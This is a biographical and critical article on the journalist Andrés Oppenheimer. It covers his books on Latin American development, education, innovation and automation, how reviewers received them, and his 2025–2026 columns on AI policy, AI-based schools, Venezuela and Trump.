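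Oppenheimer thought the biggest tall story was about natural resources. Raw materials made up only 4 percent of the world economy. When Starbucks sold a cup of coffee for $3, the grower got three cents, and the rest went to people in work such as branding, packaging and distribution. He wanted Latin America to follow Finland, which went from selling wood to designing furniture and eventually to making Nokia phones. But he overstated the case by saying that the countries with the most natural resources were the poorest and that the Nordic countries had almost none. Norway is one of the world's big oil exporters, and Finland, in his own account, started with its forests.

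Oppenheimer thought Chávez, the book's main populist, was acting rationally. Venezuela sold only oil, which people would buy with or without a trade agreement, so Chávez lost nothing by attacking the proposed Free Trade Area of the Americas and gained headlines and an excuse to stay in power. Oppenheimer thought it would be madness for Mexico, Argentina or Brazil, which exported many products, to follow him. He said oil had risen from $8 a barrel to $68 under Chávez, while the government's own statistics showed that poverty rose by 10 percent between 1999 and 2004. He expected the Venezuelan economy to collapse when the oil price fell.

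Oppenheimer was much less worried about López Obrador, then running for president of Mexico for the first time. He said the candidate had sounded like Mother Teresa in their interview, and the worst he expected was six years of paralysis and perhaps some backsliding.

To Oppenheimer, Washington's claim that Latin America was a priority was a tall story. He had once asked Madeleine Albright, Bill Clinton's secretary of state, how much of each day she spent on the region. She said 20 minutes, and people who worked for her laughed when he repeated her answer. He thought that under George W. Bush, Iraq took up nearly all of Washington's attention, and the little left went to drugs, migration and terrorism.

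Oppenheimer hoped that Latin American governments would stop undoing everything their predecessors had done. In Chile, left and right had kept the same broad economic policy, and in Brazil Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva had continued the policies of his old enemy, Fernando Henrique Cardoso.

The English version, *Saving the Americas* (2007), was aimed at Americans, with a subtitle about the region's "dangerous decline" and what the United States must do about it. In *Latin America's Dangerous Decline*, an article adapted from the book, Oppenheimer wrote that he had never expected the original to sell more than 200,000 copies and had feared that people would dismiss it as fear-mongering. They had some reason to, since the region's economy had been growing at about 5 percent a year for five years, and the economies of Venezuela and Argentina, two of the countries he criticized most, at 9 percent.

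### ¡Basta de historias!

In *Cuentos chinos*, Oppenheimer had left unsolved the problem of how Latin Americans would gain the skills to sell something else if raw materials were a dead end. He took it up in his next book, *¡Basta de historias!* (2010), whose title means both "enough history" and "enough stories." The book came out while much of the region was celebrating 200 years of independence. Oppenheimer argued that Latin American countries were so busy reexamining their past that they neglected their schools and universities.

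Vanegas Carvajal's review collects many of the figures. The University of Buenos Aires, where Oppenheimer had studied law, graduated 1,500 psychologists a year and 500 engineers. It had 3,200 history students and 1,088 chemistry students. Mexico's national university, UNAM, produced 188 history graduates a year, but only 59 in computer science and 49 in petroleum engineering. It was the only Latin American university in the world's top 200, according to the ranking Oppenheimer used. In an interview about the book, he said that South Korea had registered 8,800 patents in the United States in a year, against about 100 for Brazil and seven for Colombia.

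Oppenheimer spent five years visiting countries that had done better. He credited Finland's success to well-trained, respected teachers and attention to primary school. Singapore selected its teachers strictly and taught in English, and India had many English-speaking engineers. South Korea spent heavily on education and science, and its government strongly supported big companies. He thought these countries shared a "constructive paranoia," which Reyes Ruiz and Ramírez Meda, in *¡Basta de historias!*, explain as a feeling of never doing enough that leads a country to keep comparing itself with others.

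Latin America had good examples too. Uruguay, and then Peru, gave laptops to children in public schools, and Chile copied its innovation council from Finland. Mexico was his example of a country held back by its teachers' union, which blocked reforms and made it almost impossible to fire a bad teacher. He ended with 12 recommendations, including investing in early childhood, paying teachers to do better, attracting high-technology investment, and creating an "educational GDP" to measure progress.

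In *¿Entre la educación y la historia en Latinoamérica?*, a mostly favorable review, Julián Arévalo thought the book's title misleading, because the book compares school systems and is hardly a serious attack on history. He summarized Oppenheimer's argument that free university for everyone makes poor taxpayers support better-off students who never finish, but did not say whether he agreed. His main objection was to the countries Oppenheimer used as models. He wrote that Singapore's schools put small children under great pressure, in a country that canes adults and limits political freedom. India, he added, had trained scientists from the upper castes while much of the population couldn't read, a bad precedent for a region that already had too much inequality. He preferred Oppenheimer's examples from Latin America, such as Brazil, where government and business were working together on education.

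Vanegas Carvajal, who taught humanities at a university in Cali, was harsher. He granted that the book is clear and often right about the region's universities, but called it free-market propaganda that treats education as a product. He complained that Oppenheimer interviewed Bill Gates, Barack Obama and many ministers, but very few academics, and that he chose countries that would confirm his views. His counterexample was Iran, which had a university in the top 400. One university doesn't prove much, but he was right about the choice of countries. Oppenheimer visited successful countries and asked people there what they had done, so he could not tell which practices had caused the success.

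The claim about history has the same weakness. South Korea and China argue bitterly with Japan about the Second World War, and few countries discuss their past as much as Israel, yet all three are on Oppenheimer's list of successes. His figures show that universities were training few engineers, but not that interest in historical figures such as Simón Bolívar was the cause.

### The charge of spreading the Washington Consensus

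Poliszuk, at the Universidad Nacional de Tres de Febrero in Argentina, made a charge about Oppenheimer's columns similar to the one Vanegas Carvajal made about a book. Poliszuk used a collection of about 600 columns published from 2003 onward, and his 2016 paper concentrated on 300 that 19 newspapers had printed between 2010 and 2015.

He argued that Oppenheimer repeatedly portrayed populism as the rule of a corrupt, authoritarian leader who silences the press and buys the votes of poor, badly educated people with money from commodity exports. He collected Oppenheimer's labels, including "narcissist-Leninist," "tropical emperor" and "ineptocracy." He thought this portrayal came to look like common sense because so many large papers printed the same text. He saw it as based on the Washington Consensus, the program of privatization, open trade and fiscal discipline that international lenders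 and the US government had urged on the region from around 1990.

Poliszuk's quotations prove the repetition is real. Poliszuk also noticed that Oppenheimer's judgments could change with a country's politics. Oppenheimer counted Paraguay among the "financially responsible" countries only after its Congress had removed its left-wing president, Fernando Lugo, in 2012. Brazil fell out of favor with him around 2014, but its economy was by then in serious trouble, which was reason enough to change his mind.

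The direct evidence that Oppenheimer's columns supported the Washington Consensus is weaker than it looks. Poliszuk, in *La construcción del chavismo en la prensa latinomericana*, matched ten of the Consensus's supposed policies with quotations from the columns. Three of the ten, on IMF loans, dollarization and price controls, appear to come from a single column about the options open to Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro. Saying that Maduro could adopt the dollar does not amount to recommending it, and dollarization was never part of the original Washington Consensus. Two more come from a 2004 column about China. Still, Oppenheimer plainly favored open trade, private investment and privatization, as *Cuentos chinos* alone shows. His praise for South Korea's state-backed companies fits the Consensus less well.

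Poliszuk's most serious accusation was that several newspapers ran the columns as their own editorials, so that newspapers around the region were importing their opinions from Miami. Neither paper gives an example of this. He did document two newspapers that dropped the byline. Los Tiempos in Bolivia credited a 2007 column about Chávez to its "central newsroom," and La Estrella in Panama credited the 2012 column on YPF to its "digital newsroom." Omitting the byline was sloppy, or worse, but an unsigned article is not an editorial. Poliszuk also did not compare Oppenheimer with columnists who defended Chávez or Correa, or measure what readers believed, so he showed how widely the columns circulated but not that they changed anyone's mind.

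### Did events prove him right?

Oppenheimer doesn't seem to have answered Poliszuk. His best defense came earlier, in the 2014 interview with Lampadia. After joking that nothing is more tedious than an Argentine patting himself on the back, he said that everything in *Cuentos chinos* had come true "exactly." He said he had warned that governments would end up as poor as before, or poorer, if they spent the money from the commodity boom on subsidies instead of saving it or investing it in education and infrastructure.

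He misremembered what oil cost when the book came out in 2005. He told Lampadia it had been more than $150 a barrel, but in January 2006 he had put it at $68. In mid-2014 oil still cost over $100, and the crash that would test his prediction began only in the following months.

Venezuela's collapse then bore him out. The economy shrank by about three-quarters between 2013 and 2021, and millions of people left. American sanctions made things worse, but the collapse was well under way before the main ones began in 2017. His account of Chávez's early record holds up less well. His poverty figures ended in 2004, soon after a strike had shut down much of the oil industry. According to official figures, the poverty rate fell by more than half from 2003 to 2012, though the money behind this improvement didn't last.

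Bolivia only partly supports Oppenheimer's criticism of populism. In 2006 he dismissed Evo Morales's defense of the country's natural resources as a tall story, and in October 2014 he listed Bolivia among the countries that were "irresponsible" but lucky. Morales nationalized the gas industry, yet he also ran budget surpluses for years and built up large foreign-currency reserves. Poverty fell from about 60 percent in 2006 to about 39 percent in 2014. But Bolivia never found enough to replace the gas it extracted, and by 2023 the currency reserves were nearly gone and people were lining up for dollars. Oppenheimer was right that the money would run out, but wrong to suggest that a government that frightened foreign investors could not reduce poverty in the meantime.

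## Innovation, automation and recent work, 2014–2026

In *Cuentos chinos* and *¡Basta de historias!*, Oppenheimer had mostly told Latin American governments what to do. From 2014 his books dealt more with inventors, companies and machines, and with what people could do for themselves, while his newspaper column continued to focus on politics.

### Crear o morir

*Crear o morir* ("Create or Die," 2014) followed from Oppenheimer's complaint that Latin America depended on raw materials. For the region to sell anything else, someone had to invent new products. The subtitle refers to hope for Latin America and five keys to innovation. The bookseller El Lector's synopsis, *CREATE OR DIE*, calls his optimism about the region "surprising." This optimism was a change from 2007, when he had worried that readers would dismiss him as a fear-monger.

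Oppenheimer traveled to the world's main centers of innovation, interviewed well-known business and creativity gurus, and drew his own conclusions. He described this method in the prologue to his next book, reprinted in Porchlight Books' *The Robots Are Coming!* (2019). The method has the same drawback as his tour of successful school systems for *¡Basta de historias!*, because he didn't interview people who had done the same things and failed.

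### The 47 percent estimate

*¡Sálvese quien pueda!* (2018), roughly "every man for himself," is about what automation will do to jobs. The English translation, by Ezra E. Fitz, came out in April 2019 as *The Robots Are Coming!* Oppenheimer wrote that he hadn't been able to stop thinking about the future of work since he read a University of Oxford study that put 47 percent of American jobs at risk. He began his reporting by interviewing the researchers who made the estimate in 2013, economist Carl Benedikt Frey and machine-learning professor Michael Osborne.

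Frey and Osborne estimated which jobs machines might be able to do within a decade or two. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they looked at descriptions of 70 occupations and decided for each whether a computer could do the work. They trained a statistical model on those answers and used it to score 702 American occupations. Telephone operators scored 97 percent. The occupations that scored above 70 percent employed 47 percent of American workers. Frey and Osborne did not estimate how many jobs would actually vanish, whether employers would find the machines worth buying, or how many new jobs would appear.

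Oppenheimer did not always distinguish between jobs at risk and jobs that will disappear. At the start of the prologue he says the jobs are "at risk" over the next 15 to 20 years, but later he describes the study as predicting that 47 percent of current jobs "will disappear in the near future." His Spanish-language publisher was even less careful, and in Random House Books' *¡Sálvese quien pueda! / The Robots Are Coming!* the 47 percent applies to existing jobs in general, not to American ones.

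Other estimates at the time were much lower. A 2016 White House report, cited by The Journalist's Resource, gave a range of 9 to 47 percent of American jobs over two decades. The 47 percent was Frey and Osborne's. The 9 percent came from research for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. That research looked at the separate tasks in each job and found that most jobs include some that are hard to automate. The economist David Autor, in Undark's *Five Questions for David Autor*, called the Oxford predictions "rather sensationalist." He expected automation to affect every job, but said there was no fixed amount of work for people and machines to divide between them. Frey and Osborne's estimate was still influential. According to Oxford Martin School's *Robot-proof* (2019), it led to a research program on the future of work.

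The prologue's company examples are weaker evidence than the estimate. Oppenheimer wrote that Instagram, with 13 employees, pushed Kodak, which had employed 140,000, into bankruptcy in 2012. But Instagram was little more than a year old when Kodak filed, and Kodak's film business had been shrinking for a decade. He also compared Blockbuster's peak workforce of 60,000 with the 30 people Netflix employed as a start-up. Netflix had about 2,000 employees when Blockbuster failed in 2010.

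### What he expected for journalists, doctors and teachers

From Oxford he went to Silicon Valley, New York, Japan, South Korea, Israel and several countries in Europe and Latin America. In Japan he booked a hotel that advertised itself as the first in the world run by robots. A humanoid robot called Pepper bowed to him in a Tokyo sushi restaurant and asked how many people wanted a table, and the same model greeted him at Mizuho, one of Japan's largest banks. These scenes make good reading but were poor evidence about jobs. By early 2019 the hotel chain had retired about half its robots, which were making extra work for the staff, and Pepper's maker stopped production in 2020.

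The book covers one group of occupations at a time. Subsecretaría de Educación Básica's *¡Sálvese quien pueda!*, a chapter-by-chapter summary by education officials in the State of Mexico, gives the main forecasts.

Oppenheimer considered his own profession one of the most threatened. The number of journalists in the United States had fallen by 38 percent in a decade, from 66,000 to 41,000. In November 2016 The Washington Post published election stories written by a program called Heliograf. The editor in charge of the program told him that it would free reporters for deeper work and cover local stories that the paper had no staff for. But by Oppenheimer's own account, most of the lost jobs went because people had started reading the news free on the internet, so his figures don't show that software was replacing reporters.

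Oppenheimer expected computers to become better than any doctor at diagnosis. Daniel Kraft, a physician at Singularity University, a Silicon Valley organization that promotes new technology, told him that dermatology and radiology would change the most. Oppenheimer thought doctors would prescribe fewer drugs and more phone apps, so that patients could detect illnesses themselves, but he didn't conclude that most doctors would lose their jobs. In Israel he met Moshe Shoham, an engineer who was developing a titanium robot the size of a grain of rice to clean out arteries.

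Oppenheimer also reported that almost every study put psychologists and psychiatrists among the people least likely to lose their work to machines. This fits poorly with his earlier complaint, in *¡Basta de historias!*, that the University of Buenos Aires graduated three times as many psychologists as engineers, because it suggests that the psychology students had chosen a relatively secure profession.

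His most detailed forecast was for teachers. Robots and virtual reality would take over the teaching of facts, because machines can answer questions at any hour without tiring and adapt lessons to each child. Sensors would monitor a child's pupils or tone of voice to detect whether the child had understood the lesson. Students would learn at home and do their homework at school. Human teachers would become motivators, advisers and something like therapists, and would teach curiosity, teamwork and ethics, which he thought machines could not teach in the foreseeable future.

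### His conclusions and advice

Oppenheimer tried to avoid siding with either the optimists or the pessimists. When Martin Ford, a former Silicon Valley entrepreneur, told him that he expected mass unemployment, Oppenheimer replied that decades of fast technological change had coincided with falling poverty and shorter working hours. He also gave the optimists' favorite example, the cash machine. Bank clerks had feared for their jobs in the 1980s, but moved on to selling loans and looking after customers. But in his chapter on banks, he expected online banking to close the branches where those clerks worked.

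Oppenheimer thought automation would widen the gap between people with a good education and people without one. He thought the countries most at risk were developing countries in Latin America and South Asia, rather than the United States, Germany or Japan. In the long run, he expected people to work fewer hours in less boring jobs and have more time for conversation, reading and music.

He advised workers to keep learning all their lives, to be ready to change occupations and to find work they cared deeply about. An epilogue lists ten kinds of work that he considered safe from robots. He wanted schools to spend less time on facts and more on character and creativity. He was impressed by a public vocational school in Seoul where 455 students were learning to build and repair robots.

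The book's largest proposal for governments is a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Oppenheimer asked whether Latin American countries could afford one when many could hardly pay for their existing programs. Many economists said yes, because most governments in the region already subsidize electricity, water and transport for everybody, which costs more than a basic income would. Critics thought people would stop working or spend the money on alcohol and drugs. Oppenheimer suggested asking for community service in return. People with little schooling might spend five hours a week cleaning a park, and the better educated might tutor a child who was behind in mathematics. This answers the complaint about idleness, but someone would have to organize and check the work of millions of people, and a payment with conditions is no longer really a universal basic income.

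### How reviewers took it

Reviewers found *The Robots Are Coming!* readable but thin. Inside Higher Ed's reviewer thought Oppenheimer made a credible case that universities would move from granting degrees to offering lifelong education, but said he confused ordinary online courses with MOOCs, the free courses that anyone can join. In 2018, Publishers Weekly's reviewer called the book "breezy, superficial" and complained that he praised MOOCs without saying how many students drop out, and that he played down what would happen if a whole occupation such as truck driving disappeared. Oppenheimer also wrote that a *Star Wars* film had to recreate Carrie Fisher digitally because she had died, but she died after its release.

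The historian Jill Lepore made fun of Oppenheimer's chapter titles, such as "They're Coming for Bankers!", in a New Yorker essay excerpted in RealClearBooks' *Are Robots Competing for Your Job?* (2019). She gathered that the robots "have not yet come for the manufacturers of exclamation points." Longform's *The Robot Caravan* quotes her on a rule that the Oxford researcher Anders Sandberg gave Oppenheimer: "If your job can be easily explained, it can be automated." She called this bad luck for people whose job is to predict the future.

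The most serious criticism appeared in the New York Journal of Books' review of *The Robots Are Coming!*. The reviewer admired the reporting but found almost no evidence for the closing chapter's argument that automation will eventually make the world a better place, and noted that Oppenheimer had interviewed few workers. One worker who appears in the book is Irma, who collected parking fees in a downtown Miami garage and used to tease Oppenheimer about his ties, until a machine replaced her.

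Oppenheimer's choice of sources probably explains some of the optimism. Kraft, José Luis Cordeiro and Peter Diamandis all belonged to Singularity University. Cordeiro, a futurist, looked forward to people becoming gardeners on Mars, and Oppenheimer heard Diamandis speak about education. Penguin Random House's *The Robots Are Coming!* also carried endorsements from Diamandis and Frey.

### The forecast in 2026

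The 15 to 20 years that Oppenheimer gave for the Oxford estimate will end between 2028 and 2033, so it is too early for a final verdict, but nowhere near half of American jobs have disappeared. His warning that automation would reach office workers and professionals as well as factory workers now looks more accurate than the estimate, since chatbots can write prose and computer code.

### ¡Cómo salir del pozo!

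In *The Robots Are Coming!* Oppenheimer asked what people would do with their lives if machines did much of the work. His next book, *¡Cómo salir del pozo!* (2023), is about a related problem. HiCue Speakers, an agency that books his talks, describes the problem as growing frustration and unhappiness in a world that is getting richer. The title means "how to get out of the hole," and the subtitle refers to new strategies that countries, companies and individuals are using in search of happiness. He questioned the usual ideas of success and wrote about well-being and a sense of purpose.

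The book revises his earlier work more than its self-help title suggests. In 2006 he had judged countries by whether they attracted capital and reduced poverty. Chile, one of his favorite examples, did both for decades, yet in 2019 it had its largest protests since the end of the Pinochet dictatorship. Growth was evidently not enough to keep people content. That doesn't mean governments know how to make people happier. Happiness is harder to measure than poverty, and increasing it is much harder than reducing poverty.

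### Second thoughts about AI

By 2025 Oppenheimer was writing about AI with less enthusiasm. In *Trump's AI plan is good for tech industry*, published on August 1, he attacked President Donald Trump's July 23 plan to remove regulations on the AI industry. He thought the plan would let technology companies put profit ahead of responsibility and spread more false news, and that it might cement an alliance in which their executives adjusted their algorithms to soften criticism of Trump. He also found it inconsistent that Trump promised free expression while forbidding government agencies to buy chatbots that gave "woke" answers.

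The inconsistency was real, and Oppenheimer presented the alliance only as a possibility. His account of the law was weaker. He wrote that Section 230, an American law on internet content, gives companies immunity for what their chatbots produce. But it protects companies from liability for what other people post, while a chatbot generates its own answers, and the law's two authors have said that it does not cover those answers. For a European comparison he used the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and did not mention the EU's AI Act of 2024, which was closer to the subject. He also did not mention jobs, his main concern about automation seven years before.

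On September 18 he returned to the subject of teaching in *AI-powered schools arrive in Florida. Revolution or risk for kids?*. Alpha, a chain of private schools, had opened in Miami. Its students spend two hours each morning learning academic subjects from software and the afternoon in workshops on skills such as public speaking and entrepreneurship. Adults called "guides" motivate them but don't teach in the traditional way. Oppenheimer didn't much like this model, although it was close to what he had predicted in 2018.

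Oppenheimer asked the schools' director, Tasha Arnold, whether children would just copy answers from ChatGPT. She said that Alpha banned chatbots and used software that questioned students until they got the answer right, and that its test scores were very high. Skeptics pointed out that tuition was $40,000 a year or more, so many of the students came from wealthy, well-educated families. Oppenheimer wrote that he had always been a big fan of technology in schools but had become "more cautious" since the arrival of AI. He worried that such schools would neglect moral values, empathy and civility, which in 2018 he had trusted human teachers to look after. By 2025 he had seen a school that assigned its human staff other work.

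In August 2026 Axios reported that Alpha had about a dozen locations and was expanding to 50 campuses, though real estate problems had delayed some of them. Oppenheimer's caution about the test scores was reasonable. Scientific American found that Alpha had not released the data behind its claims, although similar software had shown promise when a teacher used it.

### Trump, Venezuela and deportations

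Only two of the 36 columns that the Miami Herald listed on its website between mid-July 2025 and early March 2026 were about AI, and another was about TikTok. Twenty-six of the headlines mentioned Trump, and 12 mentioned Venezuela. The columns also became less frequent, from nearly two a week that summer to about one a week from October.

Oppenheimer predicted the aftermath of the American intervention in Venezuela better than the form it took. His column of September 11, 2025, ran under a headline that said to "forget troops" and expect an air strike, but in January 2026 American forces entered the country and captured President Nicolás Maduro. In October 2025 Oppenheimer had asked whether Trump's policy would end in "Madurism without Maduro," and by March 4, 2026, the Miami Herald was running his column under a headline that called Delcy Rodríguez, Maduro's former vice president, the country's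 "new dictator." Editors often write headlines, so these are a rough guide to his views. In December 2025 he supported pressure on Venezuela but called Trump's "solo act" a mistake, which fits his 2017 call for the region to act together.

In February 2026 Oppenheimer returned to the subject of Cuba, writing that Trump's oil blockade would choke the island's economy and asking whether it would also end the dictatorship. He had been more confident in 1992, when his book *Castro's Final Hour* anticipated the fall of Communist rule there.

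He was harshest about deportations. A December 2025 headline called it "legally false, morally rotten" for Trump to describe immigrants as "foreign invaders." The argument goes back at least to *The Robots Are Coming!*, where he wrote that Trump had won in 2016 partly by blaming undocumented immigrants for jobs and wages that workers were losing to automation. He had also begun to describe Trump as he did Latin American populists, comparing the president's habit of putting his name on public buildings to theirs. He was friendlier to Argentina's free-market president, Javier Milei. In an April 2025 Miami Herald column, Oppenheimer credited Milei with an "economic miracle" but asked whether the recovery would survive Milei's temper.

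### Where he stood in late 2026

When *The Robots Are Coming!* appeared in 2019, his publisher described Oppenheimer as an editor and syndicated columnist with the Miami Herald. By May 2026, the author line under his August 2025 column on the paper's website called him "a former journalist for the Miami Herald." The line gives no date or reason for his departure. The paper was still publishing his columns on April 1, 2026, so he may have left that spring, or he may have left the staff earlier and continued to write for the paper from outside.

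In October 2026 Americas Quarterly, a magazine about politics and business in the Americas, described Oppenheimer as an author, an "international columnist" and the anchor of Oppenheimer Presenta on CNN en Español. It also said he had a forthcoming book on the future of Latin America.
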